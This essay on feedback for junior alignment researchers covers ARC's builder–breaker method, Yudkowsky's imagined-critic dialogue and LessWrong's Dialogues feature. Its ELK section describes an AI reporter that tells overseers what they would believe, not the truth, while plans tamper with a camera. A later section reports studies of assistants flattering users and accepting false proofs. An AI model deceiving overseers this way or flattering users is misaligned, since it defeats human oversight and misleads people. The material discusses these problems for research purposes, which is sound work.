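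They published long reviews of Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, which asks what people could build with a trillion times more computing power, and Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda on how machines could learn norms from feedback that is never fully reliable. The project then seems to have ended without producing the guidelines, most likely because each review took three people a lot of work and brought them little credit. Kokotajlo and Demski were also established researchers who could have found critics anyway, so more such reviews might still have done little for newcomers.

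LessWrong has tried other ways to organise feedback. In 2021 it began offering free comments on drafts, but only to users with at least 100 karma, which most newcomers lack. Its annual review invites people to reassess posts that are at least a year old, by which time a junior has usually moved on.

The organisation behind LessWrong also ran Inkhaven, a residency in Berkeley in November 2025 whose participants had to publish a post every day for a month, with advice from experienced writers. It announced a second round for April 2026. Residents get a reader's reaction to each of their thirty posts within a day, which is far more practice than most junior researchers get in a year. But residents can write about anything, and many of the advisers are essayists, so the advisers are better placed to notice a confusing paragraph than a flawed definition of agency. A daily deadline also favours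 ideas that can be finished in a day, whereas Oesterheld's bargaining problem took him the equivalent of six months.

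## Arguing with an imagined critic

A researcher whose post gets no comments can still write objections to it in the voice of an imagined critic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation founded by Paul Christiano, turned this into a routine called the builder–breaker method. One person can play both parts, proposing a solution as the builder, describing a case where it fails as the breaker, and then trying again as the builder.

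*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the method to the problem of getting an AI model to report what it has worked out when people can't check the answer. It includes the failed proposals along with the objections that defeated them.

### One round of the game

In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its main part is a predictor, which uses the camera's view to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. People judge the predicted videos, and the system looks for plans whose videos they will like. But a plan can produce a reassuring video by swapping the diamond for a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations, though the video doesn't show it.

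The builder therefore adds a reporter, a second part of the model that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can't grade the reporter's answers when they don't understand the plan. So the builder trains it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and people can see everything that happens, and hopes it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

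To test this, the breaker begins by describing a world where the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, as Gillen's agent does, but their nets differ. The predictor's net might record what is at each point in space, while the people's net has a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault. The builder says they hope to get a "direct translator", a reporter that converts the predictor's information into the people's terms.

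The breaker then describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. This "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer. In the easy cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers. When a plan fools people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

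Suppose the training set has 1,000 questions. If people label them all correctly, both reporters score 1,000, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If people get ten labels wrong, the direct translator scores 990, but the human simulator copies their mistakes and still scores 1,000.

The builder can argue that the breaker's world is implausible, or ask for details in the hope of finding an inconsistency. If that fails, the builder has to revise. Christiano and colleagues go through three revisions that change the training data:

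| Builder's revision | Breaker's answer |
|---|---|
| A person runs the vault, tries to fool other people, and labels the results | The reporter simulates a more careful observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of |
| AI assistants teach that person new science, allowing more advanced tricks | Training may find useful facts more cheaply than science does, so the predictor may still use some that people haven't learned |
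| People adopt whatever picture of the world best predicts the videos | That picture may contain nothing recognisable as a diamond |

In the first revision, for example, the camera's software might have a hundred flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this observer answers wrongly in training. A reporter that checks all hundred flaws answers correctly, but it will later miss an attack that depends on physics nobody knows.

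### Why a description is enough

Nobody built any of these reporters. The breaker can win without an experiment because the builder is looking for a strategy that works however the model reasons. One possible failure, even an unlikely one, rules a strategy out, much as one counterexample refutes a conjecture. A successful experiment would show only that the strategy had worked on one model. ARC sets this standard because it fears that a method that works on today's systems could fail soon after AI surpasses people, leaving too little time to find another.

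To win, the breaker needs a story in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information that shows the answer is wrong. A dispute over whether half a diamond counts as "the diamond" wouldn't qualify. Christiano and colleagues seldom spell out a case completely, but either side should be able to do so if challenged.

The standard is severe enough to rule out some strategies that would work on every system anyone actually builds. Someone also has to judge whether the breaker's world is plausible, and at ARC that was usually the people who had invented it. But the method gives a junior something definite to examine. If a senior says that a human simulator would pass the proposed training, the junior can check whether that is true, which they can't do with "this doesn't seem promising".

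### A prize for getting past the breaker

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play the builder and propose strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to handle every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported that eight of the 25 entrants won a total of $70,000.

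The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals in all. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, which is a high rate for an open problem, but winners only had to make the breaker think of something new.

ARC then published the main families of proposals, covering about 90% of the entries, with the counterexamples to each. One family used the idea that small changes in the world should cause small changes in the answers. For example, a robber might put a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, working faster on each attempt until, on the tenth, the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives much the same answers about attempts nine and ten, because much the same thing happened, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". So the builder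 penalises reporters for sudden switches.

The breaker answered that the predictor might represent the world in sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor but greatly changes what it describes, so the honest reporter's answers would change greatly too. An entrant who reads this learns which assumption failed and can look for a way to do without it.

Feedback by category can also be too coarse. In the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one entrant posted two rough ideas that ARC had said its existing counterexamples probably covered, and asked why they didn't qualify. ARC warned that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and that not winning a prize wasn't a consistent signal of a proposal's value. Another participant, who was ineligible for a prize, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000. They found no solution worth being excited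 about, but came to understand the report well enough to nitpick it, which had been the aim.

Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. This overlap may be only weak evidence that a few people arguing with themselves had found most of the plausible approaches, because the entrants had all started from ARC's report and were likely to think of similar ones.

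### Yudkowsky's fictional opponents and a real one

The breaker doesn't represent any particular person. When a writer gives an imagined critic a real person's name, that person can point out what the writer got wrong, as one did in December 2021.

The year before, Ajeya Cotra had written a report for Open Philanthropy estimating when AI would transform the world. Cotra made several guesses at how much computation this would take, based on things like the human brain and all of evolution, and calculated when somebody could afford it. Her median estimate was around 2050. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked these "biological anchors" through a fictional dialogue. He argued that AI will use computation so differently from a brain that the comparison is worthless. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers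 will have 20 watts.

One of his characters is "OpenPhil", who defends the report. Three weeks later Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, published his own defence. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, disagreed with the character on several points:

| Subject | The fictional OpenPhil | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Whether 2050 is a rough latest date | Raises this briefly | Makes it the main defence |
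| Whether AI will come from current methods | Says it will "in all probability" | Says the report doesn't depend on this |
| An old forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec | Calls it obviously far too early | Finds it impressive for its time |
| The joke that AI is always 30 years away | Calls the match with 2050 a coincidence | Doubts that past forecasts fit the joke, and puts his own median at 40 years |
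| What the report is for | Defends it as a forecast | Calls it one tool for making a forecast |

Yudkowsky had anticipated the first objection, though Karnofsky could find only one passage that addressed it. Yudkowsky had also expected his opponents to say they had already allowed for better algorithms, and to turn his doubts about forecasting against his own views.

Most of what he missed was already in print. Cotra's report has a section on what happens if people develop AI by another route, which Karnofsky quoted at length. A writer can find objections of that kind by rereading the opponent's text before writing the opponent's lines. Quotations make up about half of Karnofsky's reply. He said he quotes extensively when he criticises something because even people he respects often mischaracterise what they criticise.

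The fictional Moravec, who predicts strong AI for about 2010, has a similar problem. Readers who checked Moravec's 1988 book reported that it puts human equivalence 40 years away, which would be 2028. One traced the earlier date to a passage about when a $10 million supercomputer would be powerful enough. Karnofsky's reply also took Moravec's prediction to be 2010 to 2020, so the error seems to have carried over from the fictional debate into the real one.

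### What writing the opponent did for Yudkowsky

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the character OpenPhil points out an inconsistency. If 2050 is predictably too late, it must be at least a rough upper limit, yet Yudkowsky had denied that it was one. He wrote that there was "some justice to that", now that he had come to write the passage, and revised his position to two separate claims, that the method gives very little information about timing and that the dates were too late on his own view of AI. He found the problem without a real critic, by asking what a competent opponent would say next.

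Elsewhere Yudkowsky could not supply his critic's reply. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. This is an improvement of about 30% a year, or about fiftyfold over the 15 years from 2006. Yudkowsky argued that people should then have been able to match any AI of 2021 with the techniques of 2006 and fifty times the computing power, which seemed absurd. The OpenPhil character answers that the model fits the past very well. When the character is asked how, Yudkowsky leaves a note in place of an answer: "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here."

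Real people filled the gap in the comments. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the ELK report, suggested that extra computing power helps each algorithm only up to a point, and that newer algorithms matter partly because they can make use of more. Another commenter calculated that a modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power, but that no practical amount of computing power would make a 1995 program as strong as a modern one. The share of progress due to algorithms therefore depends on which year's performance someone wants to match.

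This was close to the report's worst error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) found that Cotra had been right about much else, but that algorithms had been improving by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she assumed. A later version of the model gives a date of about 2030 when recent figures are used. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected hadn't appeared by 2026, though he was right that 2050 was too late. Karnofsky didn't address the question about the past in his reply, so on this point the imagined debate came closer to identifying the mistake than the real opponent did.

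Another character, Humbali, keeps asking "what if you're wrong?" and gets insulted for it. One reader thought that much of the dialogue's force came from condescending to a deliberately stupid character. Yudkowsky does agree, in a closing exchange, that OpenPhil doesn't argue like Humbali. But defeating a foolish character does little to test an argument, so a writer who wants to do that should probably cut the character and give the opponent the strongest lines.

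### Experiments on disagreeing with oneself

In *Solitary Discourse Is a Productive Activity*, Zavala and Kuhn (2017) tested whether writing a dialogue makes people think more thoroughly. They gave young adults information about two candidates for mayor of a troubled city. Half wrote a dialogue between supporters of the candidates, and the other half wrote an essay weighing the candidates' merits. Everyone then wrote a script for a television spot supporting their preferred candidate.

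The dialogue group's scripts, written in at most an hour, mentioned more of the city's problems and more of the candidates' proposals than the essays did, and connected them more often. They also contained more criticisms of the proposals. On a separate task, some of the essay writers treated knowledge as a set of facts that are certain and don't depend on human judgment, while nobody in the dialogue group did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Imagining Dialogue Can Boost Critical Thinking*.

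This is encouraging, but richer writing doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. The students also had both platforms in front of them, which gave them material for each side's case, whereas a researcher defending a new definition has to find the other side's material.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students in Basel to guess the dates of 40 historical events. One group then considered why their first guesses might be wrong and made second guesses from different assumptions. A control group simply guessed again. According to The Psychologist, averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 4.1% in the first group, where 72% of people benefited, and by 0.3% in the control group.

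Averaging two guesses can help even if the second guess is bad. If the first is 30 years too early, the average will be closer to the truth than the first as long as the second falls between 30 years too early and 90 years too late. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) explain that the second guess should ideally be wrong in the opposite direction, so that the errors cancel.

A published critique, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, disputes that the instructions helped. The advantage disappears on measures of accuracy that aren't affected by how often people repeat their first answer. People may have some sense of when they can't do better, and then change their guess only because someone tells them to. Even if the 4% benefit is real, it is small and comes from averaging. A junior could use the technique to estimate a probability, such as that of one of Carlsmith's six premises, but couldn't average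 two incompatible definitions of agency.

### Objections the writer can't think of

The main limit of an imagined critic is that it can raise only objections the writer can think of. People may also invent an opponent without finding anything wrong with their own view. *Argumentative Reasoning*, a 2025 review, describes a study in which prompts led fourth-graders to write more alternative positions and more rebuttals of them, but no arguments against their own position. Adults should do better than nine-year-olds, but their essays can have the same fault and still look fair.

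Modelling a particular person helps a little. Barnett's "Nate-hat" and the exercise of predicting Yudkowsky's replies both do this. A writer who has watched a critic work can ask what that critic usually looks for, and may find an objection they wouldn't have reached from their own habits. But the fictional OpenPhil was also modelled on particular people, and it left out almost all of their main defence.

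The next step is to show the model to the person it represents. Yudkowsky did something like this in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025). He had been telling people privately that Open Philanthropy's funding had followed two bad beliefs, that AGI was probably 30 or more years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10%. He asked insiders for contrary evidence and said in advance that it would count if Open Philanthropy had let dissenters direct substantial funding, but not if it had only tolerated them.

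One respondent, who had some view into the organisation at the time, agreed that those were roughly its beliefs in 2020. But this person doubted that the beliefs had made much difference to technical grants, since funders mostly want to act on the scenarios where AI comes soon. They also remembered asking an Open Philanthropy employee for an opinion and getting no answer, because the employee didn't want researchers to fit their views to the funder's. Yudkowsky's model was therefore fairly accurate about the beliefs but, if this person is right, less accurate about their effects, and he could hardly have discovered that error by imagining the conversation again.

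A junior can do this much sooner by sending a mentor two sentences that predict the mentor's objection to a draft, with the junior's answer below, and asking whether the prediction is right. The mentor can correct it in a minute. The junior also gets to disagree without interrupting anybody, and if the mentor's real objection is different, the junior finds out before spending a month answering the wrong one.

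### AI models as critics

A language model may raise objections that the writer hasn't thought of, and unlike a mentor, it won't later write the junior a reference. The best evidence that its judgments are worth considering is the leading models' scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. But in the index's main test of argument, models rate reasoning that has already been written, so a model could do well and still fail to come up with the decisive objection when a junior asks what is wrong with a draft.

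Models also tend to agree with the user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that AI assistants gave an argument more favourable feedback when the user said they liked it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Later that year, Ivo Petrov and colleagues altered mathematical theorems to make them false and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Newer models are much stronger at mathematics and may accept fewer false statements, but no proof-checker can reveal when a model wrongly agrees with a conceptual argument.

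A junior who uses a model as the critic shouldn't tell it whose argument it is or what they hope to hear, because it may agree just to please them. Asking for criticism creates the opposite risk, that the model will find faults whether or not there are any. The junior can test for this by asking for objections to the opposite claim in a separate conversation. If those sound just as forceful, the model may only be following instructions. It also helps to ask for a specific case in which the proposal gives a plainly wrong result, as ARC requires of its breaker, since the junior can work through the case without trusting the model.

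## Written comments and live conversation compared

A junior who doubts something a mentor has said can comment on a shared document or raise the doubt in the next meeting. The junior can revise a comment before posting it, but in a meeting the mentor can immediately ask what the junior means.

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" to mean the work two people do to establish that one has understood the other. In a conversation they quote, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until she had checked it. People keep checking in this way until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

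Speakers also look for positive signs of understanding, since a lack of complaints proves little. An "uh huh" shows only that the listener thinks they have understood. A fitting reply is better evidence because it shows what the listener took the words to mean.

Like "uh huh" in conversation, a junior's reply of "thanks, fixed" doesn't show whether they understood the mentor's comment. The mentor can tell more from the rewritten sentence, which is how Yudkowsky learned in 2021 that Ngo had missed his objection to the word "will".

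### A mentor comments on a draft

Clark and Brennan list eight ways in which media differ. Three of them matter most here.

| | When a misunderstanding can surface | Can people revise before sending? | Can they reread it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting or video call | Within seconds | No | Only from notes or a recording |
| Live chat, as in 2021 | Within minutes | Yes, but the other person is waiting | Yes |
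| Comments on a draft | After hours or days | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a mentor writes "this definition is circular" in the margin. The junior assumes the problem is that it defines agents by their goals and goals by the agents that have them, and spends two days rewriting it. The mentor meant that the junior had chosen the test cases to fit the definition. In a meeting, the junior would probably have asked "circular how?" and cleared up the misunderstanding in about ten seconds.

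The delay also encourages mentors to send a lot at once. Brennan observes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people using email or letters try to establish understanding in larger instalments than people who are talking. If a comment makes five points, each depending on the one before, and the junior has a 90% chance of following each point, the chance of following all five is 59%. In conversation, the mentor can clear up a misunderstanding of the second point before starting the third.

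Talking has another advantage for teaching. Clark and Brennan report that speakers strongly prefer to notice and fix their own mistakes. In a meeting, a mentor can ask "what does that follow from?" and wait while the junior finds the gap. Asking the same question in a comment takes another day, so the mentor will often just state the flaw, which gives the junior the right answer but less practice in finding it.

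Written comments have an advantage over live conversation because people can revise them before anyone else sees them. A long pause in conversation can seem like confusion or disapproval, so people start talking before they are ready. Someone writing a comment can take an hour without anyone noticing, and use it to replace "this seems confused" with a case where the definition fails. The organisers of ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, tested the effect of revision on peer reviews by randomly choosing reviewers to receive private AI suggestions about vague or mistaken remarks. Some reviewers revised their reviews, and people comparing the versions without knowing which was which tended to find the new ones more informative. The comparison measured the quality of the reviews, so it doesn't show whether the authors who received them learned more.

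Readers expect more from words that the writer had time to revise. Clark and Brennan note that mistakes in email are harder to excuse than mistakes in speech, and a harsh comment can look deliberate for the same reason. Writers also misjudge how they come across. Justin Kruger and colleagues found in 2005 that people expected readers to detect sarcasm in their emails about as well as listeners would detect it in their voices, but the readers did much worse. This finding is about tone, so it is little evidence of whether a junior will follow an argument. It does apply when a mentor types "interesting" as a compliment, which the junior may not recognize as one.

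Rereading probably matters more in conceptual research than in most work. Clark and Brennan think listening is usually easier than reading, though abstract arguments may be an exception. A junior can also return to a written comment months later, when a second proposal fails in the same way. Fox Tree and Clark (2013), who had people direct a partner in arranging abstract shapes, point out a drawback of speech, which is that it can make people discuss things they could otherwise ignore, such as noise near the computer.

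Clark and Brennan suggest switching to another medium when a misunderstanding is hard to repair in the current one. A reasonable rule for a mentor is to call once the same written comment has needed correcting twice.

### Hours or rounds

The junior team at MIRI talked to Nate Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six. Kwa thought a short meeting every week would have been better, but Soares told him this would cost him more. Assuming five-day weeks, the two schedules compare like this:

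| | One week in six | One hour a week |
|---|---|---|
| Hours in six weeks | 20 | 6 |
| Hours a year | about 173 | about 50 |
| Rounds a year | 8 or 9 | about 50 |
| Days a year with a meeting | about 43 | about 50 |

Kwa's account in Bird Concept and colleagues doesn't explain why the option with fewer hours would have been the greater burden, but the last row suggests a reason. The weekly hour would have interrupted slightly more of Soares's days and left him no free weeks, whereas his own schedule left him about 43. Those free weeks could easily be worth 120 extra hours of talking to somebody who needs long stretches of unbroken thought.

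The junior's side of the bargain depends on how quickly a mentor can spot a mistake. Suppose a junior takes a wrong turn on a random day, and an intensive week always exposes it straight away. There is a five in six chance that the mistake falls between those weeks, when it waits two and a half weeks on average:

average wait, one week in six = 5/6 × 2.5 ≈ 2.1 weeks

With weekly meetings, the mistake waits half a week on average for the next one, and another week each time a meeting misses it. If each hour has a chance *p* of exposing it, then

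average wait, one hour a week = 1/*p* − 0.5 weeks

The two are equal when *p* is about 39%. Under the weekly schedule, a mistake with an 80% chance of coming out in an hour lasts about five days on average, while one with a 10% chance lasts nine and a half weeks.

The number of rounds of feedback matters more for mistakes a mentor can recognise from a short description, like reinventing a refuted proposal or starting a project the mentor thinks is pointless. Barnett thought the team often lost months to work that Soares didn't see as promising, and an hour a week should prevent that kind of loss. When the two people don't yet share enough background to see what the mistake is, hours of conversation matter more. According to the timestamps MIRI published, the first session between Ngo and Yudkowsky ran for more than three and a half hours. Split into weekly one-hour meetings, it would have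 taken most of a month, and they would have had to start each later meeting by recalling where they had left off.

More rounds wouldn't have fixed everything, because a round only helps if the relevant question comes up. Kwa spent months on side projects that Soares had never been excited about, and those months probably included at least one week when he worked with Soares.

A team could also keep the intensive weeks and send its mentor one page in each of the other weeks. At ten minutes a page, this would add 43 rounds of feedback and take the mentor about seven hours a year, and the mentor could choose when to read each page. Soares's team already had a text channel and didn't get much from it, so each page should include a question the mentor can answer in one line, such as "This is what we'll do next week. Would you stop us?"

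### What the documents added in 2021

Ngo and Yudkowsky used both media, chatting live and commenting on Google Docs between sessions. On 5 September they spent much of the chat on whether an AI could solve intellectual problems without becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky mentioned in passing that people do mathematics with abilities they also use to chip stone handaxes. In a summary three days later, Ngo credited him with seeing a deep connection between "solving intellectual problems and taking over the world".

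Yudkowsky commented that intellectual problems aren't special in this way, because chipping handaxes has, by default, the same connection to taking over the world if the learner picks up the skill very generally. In his view the danger comes from how general an AI's learning is, so choosing a more or less intellectual task doesn't remove it. The hint was already in the chat, but neither man noticed that Ngo had missed it until Ngo wrote a sentence that left it out.

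Clarifying one term in the documents took four days, when it would probably have taken less than a morning in a chat. Ngo used the term "oracle AGIs" in the statement of his views he shared on 25 September, and Yudkowsky asked what it meant. Ngo answered four days later, having replaced the term with a description of an AI trained only to answer questions. Seventeen minutes after that, Yudkowsky said his objection applied just as much to those AIs.

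Other people could join in, though, and one of them partly changed Yudkowsky's mind. Ngo had guessed that keeping other countries from leading in AI would take the United States and China about as much effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky called this "politically crazy talk", because AI is profitable and nobody would want to give it up. Carl Shulman agreed that it would be much harder than banning chemical weapons, but pointed out that the most advanced chips depend on a single global supply chain. On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that controlling AI chips might take cooperation on the scale of the First World War instead of the Second, at least until other countries rebuilt the supply chain. In under two hours of further comments, he and Shulman agreed that if the key company vanished, the world could replace it in ten years but not in two.

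By then their exchange of margin comments was almost a live conversation. But Shulman's point had first been on the page for nine days, and Yudkowsky could return to it when he was ready.

Writing the document seems to have changed Ngo's mind too. After listing what various international agreements would require, he concluded that he could no longer justify his initial optimism about AI governance. He also told Yudkowsky that the arguments about consequentialism had convinced him less than he expected.

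### LessWrong's debates and dialogues

Copying the 2021 chats from Discord onto LessWrong had taken a lot of work. On 1 April 2023, Ruby (2023), in *[New LW Feature] “Debates”*, announced a tool that would let people hold such exchanges on the site, live or in private with a chance to edit before publishing. For the first one, Ruby had two AI models argue about whether debate between AIs is a promising safety method. The model assigned to defend it conceded the method's limits within a few exchanges, which Ruby found suspicious.

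Some readers weren't sure the feature was real because of the date. One objected that debates put people in a mindset of trying to win, and others preferred the word "dialogue". The tool was called Dialogues when the site opened it to everyone in October 2023.

For grounding, the dialogue format is an unusual mixture of live conversation and written comments. Participants can see one another's unfinished replies as they type, which restores some of what people lose when they can't see each other's faces. They can also leave for a day and come back. The format was based on the idea that explaining something to a particular person is easier than writing for a general audience. The Kwa dialogue, one of five already published that *Announcing Dialogues* linked to, is a good example because he wrote most of his account of his year at MIRI in answer to questions from two interviewers.

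A month later the team tried to help users find a partner. Bird Concept (2023) explained in *New LessWrong feature* that users could tick the names of people they would like to talk to, and that nobody would see a tick unless it was mutual. The page listed the authors whose work each user had upvoted most in the past 18 months. After a match, both people filled in a short form about topics and format. LessWrong's *Dialogue format* page dates the launch to 16 November 2023.

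Secret ticks protect a junior from an embarrassing refusal. But one commenter said they would never message their top matches, who all knew much more than they did, for fear of distracting them from useful alignment research. Seniors are also unlikely to tick a newcomer who has published little, because they will seldom have upvoted that person's work. Two users were reluctant to tick anyone because they had no topic in mind, though they said they would probably talk to almost anyone who brought one. A list of questions, with seniors choosing which to answer, might have suited both sides better.

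Uptake of dialogues was modest. According to a prediction market about LessWrong's 2024 survey, only 20% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they knew how to make one, despite heavy promotion. One reader, in *How do you feel about LessWrong these days*, found most dialogues low in quality and liked the ones that resembled interviews. Another user was sad that people weren't using them more. The EA Forum, a neighbouring site, adopted the feature for a week of discussion about donations, but warned in *Introducing Dialogues Donation Debate Week* that it might remove the feature.

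LessWrong at first put a "New Dialogue" button in its main menu. By March 2024 users had to start a dialogue from another person's profile, and later from a separate page. Dialogues therefore never became a routine way for newcomers to get feedback, and a junior researcher who wants a dialogue in 2026 would do best to find their own partner.

The reader who preferred interviews may have identified why some worked. An interviewer tries to find out what the other person thinks, so misunderstandings come up early. Two people who each want to make a case can write pages before either checks whether they have understood the other.

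### What a junior will put in writing

Writing gives a junior time to work out a disagreement and show it to somebody else before the mentor sees it. For example, Beth Barnes, another researcher in the discussion, criticised an earlier draft of Ngo's September document two days before he shared it with Yudkowsky. Ngo had earlier been wary of discussing geopolitics in public, but the document included several claims about what the United States and China might agree to, which he labelled "wild speculations". He had already talked about governance on 14 September, so the medium wasn't the only thing that had changed, but the label was easier to attach in a document than in the middle of an argument.

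Kwa instead used the time to reconsider what he had said while upset. He had told his interviewers that he felt annoyed or angry and hoped he wasn't misrepresenting anything for emotional reasons, but that they could go back and fix it if he was. Eleven days later, he added that he still endorsed all of it. A junior who complains aloud in a meeting doesn't get that time to reconsider.

With written comments, the junior also doesn't have to watch the mentor's face. That matters with someone like Soares, whose team learned from his visible distress to disagree less. But the mentor can't tell from the page whether a junior is confused, upset or just busy. And even with a text channel, Kwa didn't raise all his disagreements with Soares, so a junior who expects a bad reaction may stay quiet in any medium.

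Written comments also leave a record. A clumsy objection that would soon be forgotten after a meeting may still be in a shared document when the mentor writes a reference, and future employers can read it in a published dialogue. Editing before publication helps only partly. On LessWrong, participants can cut their own words but can only suggest cuts to a partner's, which the partner may refuse. A junior could delete a foolish question while the senior's long answer to it remains. Before they start, the pair should agree who will read the text and whether either of them can withdraw the whole exchange.
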